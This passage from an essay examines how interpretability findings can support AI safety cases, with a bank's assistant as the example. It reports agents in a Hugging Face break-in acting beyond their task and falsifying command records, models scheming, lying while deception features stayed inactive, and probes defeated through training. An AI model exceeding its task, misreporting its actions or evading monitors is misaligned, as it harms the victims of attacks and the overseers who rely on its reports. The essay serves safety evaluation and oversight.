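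A bank can often meet such a duty without examining activations, for example by explaining that the system scored the customer's income and missed payments and that an employee made the final decision. An explanation can also be too technical to satisfy the law. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit assessment. It held that data protection law entitled the customer to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex mathematical formula was not enough. A map of several hundred features would probably not be enough either.

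An explanation of why a bank's system refused one loan is very weak evidence about the system's next thousand decisions. The customer could not learn why the bank refused the loan from a guarantee that the system makes fewer than one error in 100,000 decisions.

Official terminology adds to the confusion. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST, uses "interpretability" to refer to "the meaning of AI systems' output" in light of the system's purpose, and "explainability" to refer to an account of the underlying mechanisms. A supplier could therefore tell the bank that its assistant is "interpretable" in NIST's sense even if nobody has looked inside the model.

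### How a safety case uses a finding

Safety cases are the most developed official method for deciding how much a piece of evidence supports a conclusion. The usual definition of a safety case, from the UK Ministry of Defence, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. British regulators formally introduced safety cases in the nuclear industry in 1965.

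*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective is the claim the developer wants to establish, such as "the assistant misleads customers about fees in fewer than one conversation in 100,000". The evidence might be a search of the assistant's activations that found no sign of an intention to mislead. The argument must show why the evidence supports the claim, and the scope is the set of conditions and assumptions under which it does. Reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, so a gap in the argument counts against the developer.

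A good case also includes counter-evidence and a response to it. If the search flagged 12 conversations, the case should list them and explain why the auditors concluded that none was deceptive.

In its 2024 plans for safety cases, AISI wrote that trusting a search that finds nothing requires positive arguments that the search was reliable. For a red team (people paid to break the safeguards), that means showing its members were capable and had good reason to try hard. AISI suggested that a red team could test the accuracy of interpretability tools in the same way.

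Numerical safety objectives can require very reliable searches for hidden aims. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case in which the risk is unacceptable if the yearly probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more. Suppose a developer's other evidence puts that probability at one in 100,000, and all of the risk comes from a possible hidden aim. A search that finds nothing would bring the probability below the limit only if the method catches more than 99% of models with such an aim, assuming it raises no false alarms. With a detection rate of 51.3%, the average success rate on the easiest models in *AuditBench*, the probability would fall only to about one in 200,000.

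Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Critics object that safety cases can give false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and review.

### What AI developers have left out

Specialists in older safety-critical industries think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that some AI safety cases attach evidence directly to a claim, with no argument connecting the two. In one framework they examined, the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests on evidence alone.

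Interpretability findings make it easy to leave out the argument connecting evidence to a safety claim, because the labels on features resemble conclusions. Concluding that "the model is not deceptive" because "the deception features were inactive" requires showing that the model can't deceive anyone while those features are inactive. The lies in *The Secret Agenda* suggest that some models can.

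Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that AI developers tend to write the safety case once the model is finished, and argue that the model is safe because they tested it and found nothing wrong. In aviation, by contrast, engineers argue that a plane is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design. They also test the plane, for instance against bird strikes, but the test results are only part of their case. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to start the safety case when development begins and maintain it until the system is retired.

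An interpretability search that finds no problems is no evidence of safety if the supplier retrained the model until it passed. A safety case that covers only the finished model would look the same whether or not the supplier had done this.

Feakins and colleagues also want developers to record what they did about each hazard, how much risk remains and who has accepted it. Their example is a training method that OpenAI and Apollo Research used to cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Someone still has to be responsible for the remaining risk, and at the bank that should be a named manager with the power to switch the assistant off.

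The comparison with aviation is limited because aircraft designers choose each part for a known reason, whereas AI developers choose the training process and then have to find out what it produced. AI developers will therefore always depend more on tests of the finished product. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from older industries may work poorly for AI, and that formal methods probably will. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. Both sides object to a document written to justify a decision the developer has already made.

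### An entry for one finding

A safety case could give each interpretability finding its own entry. The entry below reuses the earlier example, a search of the bank's assistant, and adds the last three rows.

| Part of the entry | What the auditors would write |
|---|---|
| Finding | No sign of an intention to mislead customers about fees |
| What they searched | Explanations of activations from one layer, at 50 tokens in each of 2,000 conversations |
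| What they did not search | Other layers, other tokens, conversations about other subjects, the bank's tools |
| Detection rate | Caught 22 of 40 test models that misquote fees |
| False alarms | Flagged 3 of 40 test models that don't |
| Effect on the estimate | Lowers a 10% chance of danger to 5.1% |
| Model version | The exact saved weights, the system prompt and the date |
| Assumptions | The assistant resembles the test models, and nobody used this search to guide its training |
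| What would overturn it | A confirmed lie about fees, a fault in the tool, new weights, or a much lower detection rate on new test models |

In the last row, a confirmed lie would be rebutting evidence, while a fault in the tool would only be undercutting evidence and would return the estimate to 10%. A clean result is evidence of safety only if the search flags dangerous models more often than safe ones. The search would fall to that threshold if the auditors tried new kinds of planted flaw and caught only 3 models in 40.

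The entry also needs an expiry rule. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the developer allows in advance for some further improvement and needs a new case only after, for example, additional training that uses more than 10% of the original computing power. That rule may be reasonable for a claim about what a model can do, but it is too loose for a claim about a mechanism. Somani found that a mechanism can move during retraining, so the entry for such a claim should expire whenever the weights change.

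Ulurmak and Kurban similarly want researchers to validate internal indicators before anyone uses them as safety metrics. They also recommend reporting capability, robustness and disclosure separately instead of combining them into one safety score. If the bank saw only a combined score, it could not remove the contribution of an interpretability finding that later proved false.

### Who can check the finding

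Most interpretability evidence comes from the model's developer, and outsiders usually can't reproduce it because ordinary commercial interfaces return a model's text but not its activations. Ulurmak and Kurban write that a system card can be authoritative about the procedure a developer says it followed without being independent evidence of how safe its model is compared with others.

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows that even outsiders with privileged access may get little interpretability evidence. According to Henry, neither OpenAI's 51-page report nor METR's report mentions activations or interpretability, and METR's account of its methods supports the point. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists two main sources for its final analysis, both text: the agents' message board and the transcripts, which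 include the agents' written reasoning. METR couldn't query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

The lack of internal evidence probably did less harm here than Henry suggests. The agents falsified some records of the commands they ran, but METR searched for agents planning to manipulate their written reasoning and found none. Many agents wrote openly that the attack was outside their task. What they wrote was therefore a fairly good guide to what they did and why, which was most of what METR had agreed to investigate. How the behaviour arose in training was out of scope.

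METR had too much text to read, so it had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it, although about 5% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of the same model. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but could not rule them out. A deception probe might have provided a partial check, but running one requires access to the model's activations.

METR's experience also shows how much a conclusion can depend on what a developer provides. On its first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts, which contained only around 30% of the activity related to the attack. It did not learn that agents had successfully falsified records until the third visit, when OpenAI provided a much fuller set. To test whether the new set was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and traced 99 of them to agents in the set. OpenAI also chose which dates were in scope and could redact non-public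 information, though METR states that no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

In July, shortly before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR called for wider access than this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators need to run the models themselves, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. That would be a big improvement, but it wouldn't guarantee access to activations. The EU has a potentially stronger power. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can request access to a general-purpose model through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which could arguably include the model's internals.

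Outsiders can check some interpretability findings without access to the model's weights. They could choose 200 conversations at random and ask the developer for the internal readings on each, so that it can't select only favorable examples. They could also have the developer train 40 test models and, without telling it which, pick 20 to get a planted flaw. They would then count how many of the 20 the interpretability team finds. The developer would still run the tools in both checks.

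*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a company and test its specific claims, such as the claim that its monitors cover all internal use of its agents. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. The proposal concerns monitoring, but evaluators in that position could also test claims about interpretability.

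Henry cites a study in which researchers reduced a probe's detection rate to zero when they had access to the probe or could control the model's training. A developer therefore has a legitimate reason not to publish a probe that it uses as a safeguard, but this does not justify denying a trusted evaluator confidential access.

As another workaround for closed models, Henry suggests running a smaller open model on the same inputs and reading its activations instead. That might reveal suspicious inputs, but it doesn't examine the model that customers use.

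The bank has none of the Commission's powers, but it could use its contract to require the supplier to provide a complete entry for every interpretability finding it advertises, name who checked it, and notify the bank if any of the conditions that would overturn the finding occurs. If the supplier refuses, the bank may still have good reasons to use the assistant, but it should disregard the finding when deciding.
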